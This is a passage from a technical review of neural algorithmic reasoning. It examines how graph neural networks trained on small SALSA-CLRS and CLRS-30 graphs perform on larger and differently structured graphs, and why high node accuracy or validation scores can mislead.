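Four of the six SALSA-CLRS algorithms come from CLRS-30: breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and Prim's algorithm. (Prim's algorithm here builds the spanning tree with the greatest total weight instead of the usual least.) All four output a pointer from each node to its parent in a tree.

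The other two are distributed algorithms, in which each node acts only on messages from its neighbours. One finds a maximal independent set, which is a set of nodes with no two adjacent, to which no other node can be added. Each node draws a random number and joins the set if its number is smaller than all its neighbours' numbers. Nodes that join then drop out along with their neighbours, and the remaining nodes repeat the procedure. The benchmark supplies the random numbers as inputs, so there is a single correct answer. The last algorithm computes the eccentricity of a source node, which is its distance to the farthest node. The source sends out a message carrying a count of the edges crossed, and the nodes pass the largest count back. This is the only one of the six tasks whose answer is a number.

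The test graphs come in three types:

- Erdős–Rényi graphs, as in training.
- Watts–Strogatz graphs, which start as a ring where each node is linked to its 4, 6 or 8 nearest neighbours. Between 5% and 20% of the edges are then moved to random nodes, which creates shortcuts.
- Delaunay graphs, which connect random points on a plane into a mesh of triangles. Nodes have just under six neighbours on average, and there are almost no long-distance shortcuts.

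The graph types differ most in how far apart their nodes are. A search can cross an Erdős–Rényi graph of 1,600 nodes in a few steps, whereas a Delaunay graph of that size takes dozens.

Minder and colleagues trained on 10,000 Erdős–Rényi graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. They tested each graph type at 16, 80, 160, 800 and 1,600 nodes, which separates the effect of a new graph type from the effect of size. They compared the pointer graph network with a graph isomorphism network, GIN(E), in which each message is the neighbour's state, and with RecGNN, a recurrent network described below. All three networks take the maximum over incoming messages and receive the true number of steps. Hints brought no consistent benefit, and the scores that follow are averages over five runs trained without them.

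### Accuracy from 16 to 1,600 nodes

The pointer graph network was the best of the three on most tasks. Its node accuracy on Erdős–Rényi graphs was as follows, in percent:

| Task | 16 nodes | 80 | 160 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| Maximal independent set | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| Dijkstra | 99.6 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
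| Spanning tree | 97.3 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 75.7 | 71.9 |
| Depth-first search | 74.2 | 41.2 | 29.9 | 27.8 | 25.8 |
| Eccentricity (graph accuracy) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 64.6 |

Breadth-first search and the independent set lose about one point over a hundredfold increase in size, while the spanning tree loses 25 points. Eccentricity shows no loss up to 800 nodes, fifty times the training size, and then drops by a third, so a test that stopped at 800 nodes would not have shown the drop.

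On the other graph types, the results at 1,600 nodes look quite different:

| Task | Erdős–Rényi | Watts–Strogatz | Delaunay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.9 | 80.6 | 40.3 |
| Maximal independent set | 98.9 | 93.3 | 99.3 |
| Dijkstra | 92.2 | 72.5 | 51.0 |
| Spanning tree | 71.9 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| Depth-first search | 25.8 | 21.3 | 35.4 |
| Eccentricity (graph accuracy) | 64.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 |

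The score for breadth-first search on Delaunay graphs falls from 100% at 16 nodes to 98.2%, 90.4%, 53.6% and finally 40.3% as the graphs grow. The large loss appears when a graph is both large and of a type where distances grow with size. Changing only the graph type or only the size does little harm. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) studies one way this can happen, premature floods, in which a network marks nodes as reached before the search has reached them.

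The independent set is the exception, with 99.3% on the largest Delaunay graphs. The number of rounds its algorithm takes grows only logarithmically with graph size, and whether a node joins the set depends mostly on nearby nodes.

Minder and colleagues suggest that eccentricity poses another difficulty because the answer grows with the graph, so the network has to output numbers larger than any it saw in training. On Delaunay graphs, the network got every answer right at 80 nodes, 76.9% at 160 and none at 800.

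Learned depth-first search fails on every type of graph. It scores higher on Delaunay graphs than on Erdős–Rényi graphs, but nodes in Delaunay graphs also have fewer neighbours to choose from. Picking a neighbour at random would be right about 18% of the time on Delaunay and Watts–Strogatz graphs and about 10% on Erdős–Rényi graphs. The 21.3% score on Watts–Strogatz graphs is barely better than guessing.

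Guessing also inflates the weaker networks' scores on the independent set task. The set contains roughly a quarter of the nodes in an Erdős–Rényi graph of this density, so a network that answered "no" for every node would score about 75%. GIN(E) scored 80.8% at 1,600 nodes.

The ranking of networks at 16 nodes did not always hold at 1,600. On the spanning tree problem, the pointer graph network scored 97.3% at the training size and GIN(E) scored 92.6%. At 1,600 nodes, GIN(E) was one point ahead on Erdős–Rényi graphs and about eight points ahead on the other two graph types. Scores also varied more between runs of the same network at the larger size. On Dijkstra's algorithm, RecGNN averaged 98.5% over five runs at 16 nodes, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. At 1,600 nodes, it averaged 60.6%, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points. Some runs had found a much better solution than others,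 which was hard to tell from their scores at 16 nodes.

### From node accuracy to graph accuracy

A node accuracy of 98.9% sounds like near-success, but on a graph of 1,600 nodes it means about 18 wrong nodes. For the pointer graph network on breadth-first search, the table compares the measured graph accuracy with $a^n$, the value that independent errors would give for $n$ nodes at node accuracy $a$:

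| Nodes | Node accuracy (%) | Wrong nodes per graph | Graph accuracy if errors were independent | Measured graph accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 99.8 | 0.16 | 85% | 88.7% |
| 160 | 99.5 | 0.8 | 45% | 54.9% |
| 800 | 99.0 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 98.9 | 17.6 | below 0.00001% | 0.0% |

The simple formula works fairly well. The measured values are somewhat higher than it predicts, as they would be if errors were clustered, but this is weak evidence of clustering because rounding and variation between runs could also produce the gap. A node accuracy of 99.85%, which also rounds to about 99.8%, would predict a graph accuracy of 89% at 80 nodes. Graph accuracy at 160 nodes had a standard deviation of 21.5 points across runs, and a few good runs raise the average of $a^n$ above the value computed from the average $a$.

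The independent set task gives clearer evidence. At 160 nodes its node accuracy was also 99.5%, but the network solved 74.1% of graphs completely, compared with 54.9% for breadth-first search. A node that wrongly joins the set usually makes some of its neighbours wrong too, so the same number of wrong nodes is concentrated in fewer graphs. This clustering only delays the decline, and at 1,600 nodes the network solved 2.0% of graphs completely.

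On the harder tasks, whole-graph accuracy fell close to zero at much smaller sizes. For Dijkstra's algorithm, it fell from 94.6% at 16 nodes to 37.8% at 80, 5.2% at 160 and zero at 800. For the spanning tree, it fell from 79.2% at 16 nodes to 2.0% at 80.

If errors are independent, a network that gets 90% of graphs fully correct can make an error on at most about one node in 150 when graphs have 16 nodes, and one in 15,000 when they have 1,600. The error rate per node therefore has to fall in inverse proportion to the size of the graph, but in these experiments it rises. The pointer graph network's 1.1% error rate on breadth-first search is about 170 times the limit for 1,600 nodes. A low error rate per node on small inputs doesn't show that large outputs will be fully correct, even if the rate stays the same.

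How much this matters depends on what the answer is for. Someone who wants a single route through an Erdős–Rényi graph may need only four correct pointers, and at 98.9% accuracy each, all four are right about 96% of the time. When two neighbours are equally close to the start, SALSA-CLRS accepts only one of them as the parent, so some of the search trees that graph accuracy counts as wrong probably still give shortest routes. Ties don't explain the errors on Dijkstra's algorithm, because randomly drawn edge weights almost never produce two routes of exactly equal length.

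*GraphBench* (2025), a later benchmark with seven algorithmic tasks, cites CLRS-30 and SALSA-CLRS as evidence that graph networks perform strongly on graph problems when they receive hints and other graph information. This claim fairly describes some of the node accuracies but is hard to reconcile with the graph accuracies at 800 nodes and above.

### Networks designed for large graphs

RecGNN comes from *Learning Graph Algorithms With Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* (2022), by Grötschla, Mathys and Wattenhofer, who set out to train on small graphs and run the same network on much larger ones. They relied on three techniques. Skip connections feed the original input back in at every step, so the network does not have to preserve it through a long run. State regularization penalises large values in the node states, which might otherwise grow from step to step. Edge convolutions compute each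 message from the states at both ends of an edge. In the version that Minder and colleagues tested, the update is

$$h_v' = \mathrm{GRU}\left(\max_{w \in N(v)} \Theta(h_v, h_w),\; h_v\right)$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of node $v$, $\Theta$ is a small learned network, and GRU is a gated unit that mixes the new information with the old state.

Minder and colleagues credit this design with scaling to 1,000 times the training size. Later tests were less favourable, although all three of the design's inventors took part in them. Mathys, Grötschla and colleagues (2023), in *Flood and Echo Net*, trained several networks on graphs of 10 nodes and tested them at up to 1,000. In one task, the network has to say for each node whether its distance from a marked source is even or odd. In another, it has to say which nodes of a tree lie on the path between two marked nodes. RecGNN got to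 run for 1.2 rounds per node, which is enough for information to cross any of these graphs. GIN always ran for five rounds. The scores at 1,000 nodes, in percent, were:

| Network | Distance, nodes | Distance, graphs | Path, nodes | Path, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 53 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Pointer graph network | 50 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| RecGNN | 78 | 0 | 99 | 79 |
| Flood and Echo, random origin | 58 | 0 | 98 | 48 |
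| Flood and Echo, fixed origin | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |

(These follow the labels in the paper's appendix. The main text appears to have the two tasks the wrong way round.)

The pointer graph network's scores of 50% on the distance task and 96% on the path task both reflect little or no ability. Half of all distances are even, so guessing would score about 50%. In a large tree hardly any nodes lie on the path, so a network can score 96% by answering "no" nearly everywhere. RecGNN did learn something that carries over to a hundred times the training size. On the path task it solved 79% of graphs, with a standard deviation of 37 points between runs. On the distance task it solved 45% of graphs at 100 nodes and none at 1,000.

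Flood and Echo Net changes the order in which nodes communicate. In a standard message-passing network, every node sends messages at every step. In Flood and Echo Net, ordinary code first computes each node's distance from a chosen origin. In the flood, the nodes at distance 1 update their states from the origin's message, the nodes at distance 2 update from those at distance 1, and so on to the edge of the graph. In the echo, the messages travel back layer by layer to the origin. One flood and one echo make up a phase, which reaches the whole graph whatever its size and sends only a constant number of messages along each edge. A larger graph automatically gets more steps, so nobody has to specify the number.

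On SALSA-CLRS, a single phase gave much better whole-graph results for breadth-first search on Erdős–Rényi graphs:

| Nodes | GIN(E) | Pointer graph network | RecGNN | Flood and Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 80 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 98.9 |
| 160 | 57.5 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 95.1 |
| 800 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 26.1 |
| 1,600 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.1 |

The improvement moves the collapse from about ten times the training size to about fifty times. However, the network learned less than this suggests, because Mathys and colleagues placed the origin at the node where the search starts. This built the distances that breadth-first search computes into the order of the messages, so the network mainly had to choose the right parent among the neighbours one layer closer to the start. Even so, on Delaunay graphs it solved 77.2% at 80 nodes, 19.7% at 160 and none at 800.

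The network's other clear gain was on eccentricity, where it solved 81.5% of the largest Erdős–Rényi graphs, compared with 64.6% for the pointer graph network. The textbook method for that task is also a flood followed by an echo. The network did worse on tasks whose algorithms have a different structure. At 1,600 nodes, its node accuracy was 59.6% on Dijkstra's algorithm, compared with 92.2% for the pointer graph network, and 48.9% on the spanning tree, compared with 71.9%. Running more phases improved the results for Dijkstra's algorithm and the independent set.

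In the two Flood and Echo rows for the distance task, the network solved every graph of 1,000 nodes when the origin was the marked source. When the origin was a random node, the same design got 58% of nodes right, close to chance, so most of its success at large sizes came from its designers' choice of starting point. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) uses a different constraint, restricting the network's states to a finite set, and tests it on SALSA-CLRS graphs over the same range of sizes.

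## Does a high score show that the algorithm was learned?

A high score alone does not show that the algorithm was learned. Networks with perfect accuracy at the training size can get most answers wrong on larger inputs, as the 2022 baselines showed. High accuracy on larger inputs is better evidence, but one network that scored 98.69% on the larger graphs of a CLRS-30 task failed on 993 of 1,000 pairs of graphs designed to test whether it could really do that task.

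### Accuracy at the training size

In image classification, researchers have often found that a model's accuracy on a new kind of image rises linearly with its accuracy on the familiar kind. When this holds, the model that does best on familiar images is a good choice for new ones. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, looked for the same relation in neural algorithmic reasoners and did not find it. For four algorithms, they plotted accuracy on small inputs against accuracy on larger ones at different points in training. Either there was no linear relation or its slope was far from one.

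The most extreme result came from the task of finding every bridge in a graph. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected graph in two. Accuracy on larger graphs rose from about 30% to above 90% after accuracy on small graphs was already almost perfect, so tests on graphs of the training size would have missed most of the improvement.

Mahdavi and colleagues also compared four processors, which they trained without hints on 100,000 examples per task. One passes messages along the graph's edges, one uses attention between edges that share a node, and the other two combine these methods. The table gives the lowest and highest of the four average scores, in percent.

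| Task | 16 nodes (validation) | 64 nodes (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Articulation points | 100.00 | 69.59–88.92 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 10.06–17.25 |
| Bridges | 99.08–100.00 | 82.57–98.69 |
| Depth-first search | 99.22–99.93 | 19.04–25.03 |
| Matrix chain order | 99.33–99.52 | 68.70–76.29 |
| Longest common subsequence | 75.00–100.00 | 58.85–88.56 |

A perfect validation score preceded perfect accuracy on larger inputs for breadth-first search, but near-total failure for sorting. A low validation score is more informative. On the longest common subsequence, the message-passing network scored 75.00% in validation and 58.85% on larger inputs, while the other three networks scored almost 100% in validation and about 87% to 89% on larger inputs. Validation can rule out a network that has not learned the task even at the training size, but it can't rank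 the remaining networks by how well they will perform on larger inputs.

Mahdavi and colleagues argue that inputs of different sizes in these tasks have little in common except the algorithm that produces the answers. Part of a photograph of a dog usually still shows a dog, but the right answers for part of a graph can be quite different from those for the whole graph. For example, if depth-first search goes round a ring of nodes, deleting the first edge it takes makes it go round the other way, which reverses every pointer.

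The validation set is also small. In a task with one answer per node, 32 inputs of 16 nodes give 512 answers. If errors are independent, a network that gets all 512 right could still have an error rate of up to 0.58% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, it would make at least one mistake on 31% of 64-node inputs, even if the rate did not rise with input size.

More validation inputs would narrow that range, but they would not necessarily reveal which network does best on larger inputs. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, trained a graph transformer to find minimum spanning trees, using eight variants of the training objective. On 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes, the average F1 scores of the eight variants all lay between 0.9981 and 0.9987. On graphs of 64 nodes, individual runs scored anywhere from 0.761 to 0.964.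 (The first score is for the finished tree and the second for each edge separately.)

### Choosing among networks with perfect scores

CLRS-30 keeps the version of the network with the highest validation score, but when many versions score 100%, the researcher must decide how to break the tie. In the bridges run, the first version with a near-perfect validation score reached about 30% on larger graphs, while the last reached above 90%. Mahdavi and colleagues kept the last. This works if longer training continues to improve performance on larger inputs, which researchers cannot confirm from the validation score.

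Retraining the same design can also produce networks that score about the same at the training size but differently on larger inputs. On matrix chain order, networks that all scored about 99.5% at the training size scored either about 60% or about 80% on larger inputs. The message-passing network's standard deviation over three runs was 0.03 points in validation and 9.55 points at 64 nodes. On bridges, both combined processors scored 100% in validation in every run. On larger graphs, one averaged 98.69% with a standard deviation of 0.51 points, and the other averaged 82.57% with a standard deviation of 17.44 points.

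To see how the two accuracies change as the weights change gradually, Mahdavi and colleagues mixed pairs of trained networks. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two networks of the same design, the mixture has weights

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (network B) to 1 (network A). They tested the mixtures at both sizes for three networks trained on matrix chain order. The networks were about equally accurate on small inputs, but the mixtures between them had very different accuracies on larger ones.

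Three other tasks showed further mismatches. For one pair of networks, the mixture that was most accurate on larger inputs was the least accurate on small ones. For another pair, the halfway mixture was more accurate on larger inputs than on small ones. Nobody would normally use such mixtures, but if accuracy at 16 nodes were a good guide to accuracy at 64, accuracy should at least peak at the same mixtures for both sizes.

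One solution is to validate on larger inputs. A researcher could train on 16 nodes, choose the version of the model that does best on 32, and test it on 64. This would be an easier test than CLRS-30 because it would measure how well accuracy at 32 nodes carries over to 64.

### The bridges test

The 2022 message-passing baseline scored 72.69% on bridges at 64 nodes, and the best combined processor raised this to 98.69%. Mahdavi and colleagues then asked whether the task was solved, and noticed that nearly all the bridges in the test graphs were in short chains of nodes hanging off a well-connected main part.

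To test a different kind, they built pairs of graphs as follows:

1. Generate two random graphs, or communities, and join them with one randomly chosen edge. That edge is a bridge, because it is the only connection between the communities.
2. Make a second graph by adding another random edge between the same two communities. The first edge is no longer a bridge, because there is now another way across.
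3. Count the pair as solved only if the network labels the first edge correctly in both graphs.

Guessing would solve 25% of pairs. The network solved seven out of 1,000, or 0.70%.

A network scores far below chance if it nearly always gives the same answer for both graphs in a pair. Answering "not a bridge" every time would be right for one graph in each pair and solve no pairs. If Mahdavi and colleagues had scored the graphs separately, the same network could have had about 50% accuracy on these edges, which would have looked like guessing.

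The two graphs in a pair can look identical around the first edge. To tell them apart, a network has to detect whether another route connects the edge's two ends, and that route may pass through distant parts of both communities. A chain attached to the main part of the graph is much easier to recognise because it ends in a node with only one neighbour.

Random graphs are very unlikely to contain the harder kind of bridge. Take a graph of 64 nodes in which each edge is present with probability $p = \ln 64/64$, or about 6.5%. (*MINAR* uses this formula for bridges and articulation points, and denser graphs for most other tasks.) On average, about four nodes have a single neighbour, and each of their edges is a bridge. For a bridge to have 32 nodes on each side, exactly one of the 1,024 possible edges between the two halves must be present. Adding up this probability over all ways to divide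 the nodes into halves gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{64}{32} \cdot 1024\,p\,(1-p)^{1023} \approx 9 \times 10^{-11}$$

so fewer than one graph in ten billion contains such a bridge. Much denser graphs usually have no bridges at all. A network that recognises only hanging chains can therefore score very well on random graphs of any practical density.

### When several algorithms fit the same data

The training data can have the same weakness as the test data. If every training graph is a tree, there is only one route from the start to each node, so breadth-first and depth-first search produce the same pointers. No amount of such data indicates which of the two algorithms the network is supposed to learn.

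Breadth-first and depth-first search give different results even on a triangle. Suppose nodes A, B and C are all connected to one another and the search starts at A. Breadth-first search reaches B and C directly from A, so both point to A. Depth-first search goes from A to B and then from B to C, so C points to B. A network that learned the wrong algorithm from trees would make a mistake on this three-node graph.

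The same problem arises whenever training includes few cases on which two rules give different answers, even if, as in CLRS-30, not all the graphs are trees. It also explains the errors that Mohsenvand traced on strongly connected components. Veličković and colleagues acknowledged in the benchmark paper that a small set of inputs and outputs may not identify the algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes a similar effect in deciding which nodes are connected by a path. Depending on the training graphs, a transformer learns either a correct algorithm or a rule of thumb based on how many neighbours each node has.

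A sorted list doesn't show which algorithm produced it, so researchers have to look inside the network. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort and applied its output decoder after every step instead of only at the end. On 64 lists of 16 elements, the decoder produced the correctly sorted list in 32 cases after four steps and in 52 after ten. Real insertion sort did not finish any of these lists before step 14. The network was evidently not running insertion sort, although its training included the algorithm's intermediate steps.

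A different method may work just as well. A network could in principle sort a whole list in one step, because a maximum can pick out an element's predecessor from any number of candidates. But the 2022 message-passing baseline scored only 19.81% on insertion sort at 64 elements, so the method such networks learn at 16 elements does not seem to work at every size.

### What 32 test inputs can show

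Suppose a network gives a fully correct answer on all 32 inputs of a standard CLRS-30 test set. If its true failure rate on inputs of this kind is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^{32}$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-q)^{32} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/32} \approx 8.9\%$$

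So a network with a perfect test score could still fail on about one input in eleven. FloydNet's perfect scores on 13 tasks leave the same uncertainty if they rest on the standard 32 inputs. Larger test sets reduce it roughly in proportion to their size:

| Test inputs, all answered correctly | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,048 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

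(The larger CLRS-30 test sets have 2,048 inputs.)

Counting nodes instead of graphs doesn't tighten the bound on the error rate. The 32 graphs of 64 nodes contain 2,048 nodes, so if errors are independent, a perfect score puts the error rate per node below 0.15%. Over 64 nodes, that still allows errors in up to 8.9% of graphs, the same bound as counting graphs gives.

These limits apply only to inputs from the same generator, and random graphs of one size and density are very similar. CLRS-30 uses an edge probability of 0.5 for most graph tasks. At that probability, a 64-node graph has 1,008 edges on average, and about 95% of such graphs have between 960 and 1,050. More samples from such a generator give a better estimate of the average failure rate, but they add few unusual cases. Even a billion of the sparse graphs described above would probably not include one with a bridge that has 32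 nodes on each side. Such rare inputs have to be built on purpose, like the multiplications with long rows of zeros on which the Neural GPU failed.

### Tests with structured inputs

Some later benchmarks try to vary the random graphs themselves. *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice* (2025) includes a bridges task and generates graphs by linking separate components, with settings chosen to give a reasonable number of bridges. *GraphBench* changes both the type and the size of the graphs between training and testing, and reports that its networks do not fully handle either change. *Tropical Attention* (2025) recommends testing networks on longer inputs, unfamiliar values, and inputs altered by an adversary, and treats success on all three as strong evidence that a network has learned the procedure.

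Dong and Qin used a test closer to the paired bridges test, making changes whose effect on the right answer they could prove. When all weights are different, a minimum spanning tree leaves out an edge exactly when that edge is the heaviest on some cycle. They attached a second graph to the first through a single new edge. No cycle can pass through that edge, so every original edge must keep its label, in the tree or out of it.

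After training on graphs of 16 nodes, the graph transformer was tested on 10,000 graphs of 64 nodes. In its best run, it had an F1 score of 0.98 and solved 1,522 graphs with no errors. When another 64 nodes were attached to each of these 1,522 graphs, the network changed at least one original label on 945 of them, or 62%. Over three runs, the figure ranged from 53.3% to 65.9%. A correct algorithm would have ignored the irrelevant additions, so the network had reached its correct answers on those graphs by some other method.

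Size accounts for much of this, because the enlarged graphs had 128 nodes, eight times as many as the training graphs. When the combined graph had only 16 nodes, the network changed a label on 0.26% to 0.45% of the graphs it had solved. When graphs were enlarged to 128 nodes, a network trained on 64-node graphs still changed a label on 16% of those it had solved. The connecting edge hardly mattered at the larger size, since adding the second graph without connecting it to the first had almost the same effect.

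Dong and Qin used several methods to train networks to ignore irrelevant additions, then tested them on 16-node graphs with 16 extra nodes attached. The training reduced the share of graphs on which an original label wrongly changed from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy.

They then attached the second graph through two edges instead of one, which can create a cycle through both parts and remove an original edge from the tree. They kept only the cases where a standard algorithm confirmed that an original edge had been removed. The conventionally trained network changed its answer for that edge in 97.6% of cases, but the networks trained to ignore additions did so in only 66.0% to 79.0%. These networks had partly learned to ignore attached graphs even when the attachment changed the correct answer.

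When Dong and Qin instead changed the answer by lowering the weight of an edge inside the original graph, all the networks responded about 99.5% of the time, so this check would not have revealed the loss.

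## Which changes in a larger input cause the errors?

Several things change at once when an input grows from 16 to 64 nodes, and each algorithm is sensitive to different ones. In CLRS-30, the position labels move closer together, the average number of neighbours in a typical graph task rises from 7.5 to 31.5, and each node has about four times as many candidates to compare. Most algorithms also run for more steps. Tests that change one thing at a time suggest that the errors come mainly from size in depth-first search, extra neighbours in spanning-tree algorithms, and unfamiliar distances in shortest-path algorithms.

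### Position labels get closer together

CLRS-30 gives node $i$ the position label $(i-1)/n$. Consecutive labels are 0.0625 apart in a 16-node graph and about 0.0156 apart in a 64-node graph. Depth-first search starts at the node with the lowest label and always moves to the unvisited neighbour with the lowest label.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the labels. They took a network with perfect accuracy on depth-first search at 16 nodes and gave it the first 16 nodes of 64-node graphs, with the edges between them. These subgraphs are random graphs of the same size and density as the training graphs, so the search is no harder or longer, but their labels all lie between 0 and 0.25. The network failed on them. It had learned to compare labels at the spacing it saw in training, but not in general.

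One remedy is to randomise the labels. Mahdavi and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues both replaced the evenly spaced labels in training with random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted so that the nodes keep their order. With 16 random labels, the chance that two consecutive ones are less than 1/64 apart is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{64}\right)^{16} \approx 22\%$$

so the network often sees gaps as small as those in the 64-node tests. Only about 1% of the gaps are below 1/1,600, however, so the remedy should be weaker on much larger graphs. Mahdavi and colleagues found that random labels slowed training down, and therefore used them for only about half of the training graphs.

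For a network that sends messages along the edges of the graph, randomising the labels raised accuracy at 64 nodes from 26.6% to 47.9% on maximum subarray and from 80.7% to 92.1% on matrix chain order. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested a network that sends messages between all pairs of nodes. For this network they tried a third option, which replaces the numbers with a flag on each pair of nodes showing which comes first. The flags for any 16 nodes are the same whatever the size of the graph. The table gives percentage accuracy at the larger test size.

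| Task | Evenly spaced labels | Random labels | Order flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum subarray | 23.81 | 48.99 | 46.27 |
| Matrix chain order | 65.19 | 91.50 | 80.92 |
| Depth-first search | 15.07 | 25.29 | 28.19 |
| Topological sorting | 68.77 | 70.06 | 67.25 |
| Naïve string matching | 11.51 | 7.13 | 6.48 |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 99.67 | 99.72 | 99.71 |
| Breadth-first search | 99.90 | 100.00 | 99.82 |
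| Average | 54.85 | 63.24 | 61.23 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first three tasks. String matching did not improve, although Ibarz and colleagues had singled it out as a task where random labels help. Their large gain on naïve string matching therefore probably came more from other changes, such as varying the pattern length.

Depth-first search reached only 28% even with the order flags, which have no spacing to change. The flags add another difficulty, because the network has to combine many comparisons to work out a node's exact place, and that skill must also carry over to larger graphs. Still, label spacing seems to explain the failure on the cut-out graphs but only a small part of the failure on full 64-node graphs. Across all 24 distinct tasks, random labels raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points, depending on the processor.

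### More nodes or more neighbours?

CLRS-30 keeps the edge probability fixed, so a larger graph also has more neighbours per node. Training on denser graphs can't fully make up for this, because a node in a 16-node graph has at most 15 neighbours, less than half the average in the 64-node test graphs.

Mahdavi and colleagues separated the two changes with graphs in which every node has exactly the same number of neighbours. They made three datasets, each with 100,000 training graphs and 1,000 test graphs:

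| What changes | Training graphs | Test graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes only | 16 nodes, 4 neighbours each | 32 nodes, 4 neighbours each |
| Neighbours only | 32 nodes, 4 neighbours each | 32 nodes, 8 neighbours each |
| Both | 16 nodes, 4 neighbours each | 32 nodes, 8 neighbours each |

The network sent messages along the edges and trained without hints. Each cell below gives two percentage scores, the first on new graphs of the same kind as the training graphs and the second on the test graphs.

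| Algorithm | Nodes only | Neighbours only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.00 → 99.92 | 100.00 → 100.00 | 100.00 → 100.00 |
| Depth-first search | 100.00 → 81.76 | 99.63 → 98.91 | 100.00 → 74.63 |
| Topological sorting | 99.93 → 93.76 | 99.69 → 98.56 | 99.94 → 94.30 |
| Prim | 98.43 → 95.33 | 97.36 → 85.72 | 98.56 → 87.02 |
| Kruskal | 62.22 → 61.66 | 63.41 → 51.69 | 62.46 → 49.80 |
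| Floyd–Warshall | 86.58 → 64.51 | 78.40 → 51.98 | 87.03 → 63.84 |

On depth-first search, the network's accuracy fell by 18 points when the number of nodes doubled and by less than one point when the number of neighbours doubled. On Prim's algorithm, it fell by 3 points with more nodes and 12 with more neighbours. The differences are larger for graph accuracy, the percentage of graphs the network solved completely. On depth-first search, graph accuracy was 3.67% with more nodes and 81.57% with more neighbours. On Prim's algorithm, it was 53.20% with more nodes and 4.47% with more neighbours.

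On Floyd–Warshall, the network's score fell by 22 points when graphs had more nodes and by 26 when nodes had more neighbours. Making both changes together lowered it by 23 points, about as much as either change alone. The network did not solve a single graph completely in any of the three tests. But it had not mastered the algorithm on the kind of graph it was trained on either, so the two changes account for only part of its errors.

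Doubling the number of nodes also halves the gap between position labels, from 1/16 to 1/32. This smaller gap may therefore cause part of the 18-point loss on depth-first search.

Extra neighbours probably hurt the spanning-tree algorithms because they bring the weights of the lightest edges closer together. Prim's algorithm repeatedly adds the lightest edge leading out of the tree so far. If a node has $K$ edges with random weights between 0 and 1, the two lightest differ by $1/(K+1)$ on average, which is 0.20 for four neighbours and 0.11 for eight. A small error in comparing weights that would be harmless with four neighbours can therefore change the answer with eight.

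*GraphBench* can't separate these effects, because all 21 of its algorithmic datasets change the size and the type of graph together.

### Unfamiliar local structure

*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason why neighbour counts matter. It uses $d$-patterns to describe the information a node can get from its surroundings. The 0-pattern is the node's own input. The 1-pattern adds the number of neighbours with each possible input, the 2-pattern adds the number of neighbours with each 1-pattern, and so on. If all nodes have the same input, the 1-pattern is the number of neighbours.

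After $d$ rounds of message passing, a standard graph network must give the same output to any two nodes with the same $d$-pattern. Yehudai and colleagues proved a kind of converse: a network with two more layers can give any chosen output to each pattern in a finite set. Such a network can therefore give correct outputs for every pattern that occurs in small graphs and wrong ones for all others. So if every large graph contains at least one new pattern, some weights solve the task perfectly on small graphs but make arbitrarily large errors on large ones.

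For example, a network can count the edges in a graph by adding up the number of neighbours of every node and halving the total, which works at any size. Another network could do the same but use the wrong number for any node with more than 20 neighbours. The two networks give the same answers on training graphs where no node has more than 20 neighbours.

Some solutions work on small graphs but fail on larger ones, and Yehudai and colleagues tested whether training produces them. They labelled random graphs with the outputs of a network with random weights, which guaranteed that a solution valid at every size existed, and trained a second network to reproduce the labels. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3. The second network had almost no error on new graphs of this kind, but its error rose as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes. It did much better when Yehudai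 and colleagues lowered the edge probability in larger graphs to keep the average number of neighbours constant. On 100-node graphs, its error was lowest at an edge probability of 0.15, where nodes have about as many neighbours as in training.

These networks add up the messages from a node's neighbours, so doubling the number of neighbours roughly doubles the sum. The failure could therefore come from unfamiliar values as much as from unfamiliar patterns. Most neural algorithmic reasoners instead take the maximum, which grows much less as neighbours are added, so the result may not fully apply to them.

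Mahdavi and colleagues object that the analysis explains little about algorithms. An algorithm often takes so many steps, sometimes more than there are nodes, that a node's $d$-step surroundings contain the whole graph. In a 64-node graph with an edge probability of 0.5, the chance that two given nodes have no neighbour in common is $0.75^{62}$, or about two in a hundred million, so two rounds of messages normally reach every node. Each larger graph then contains new patterns because it is larger. The theorem allows failure on every algorithm, and it can't explain why networks trained on breadth-first search do so much better on larger graphs than those trained on depth-first search.

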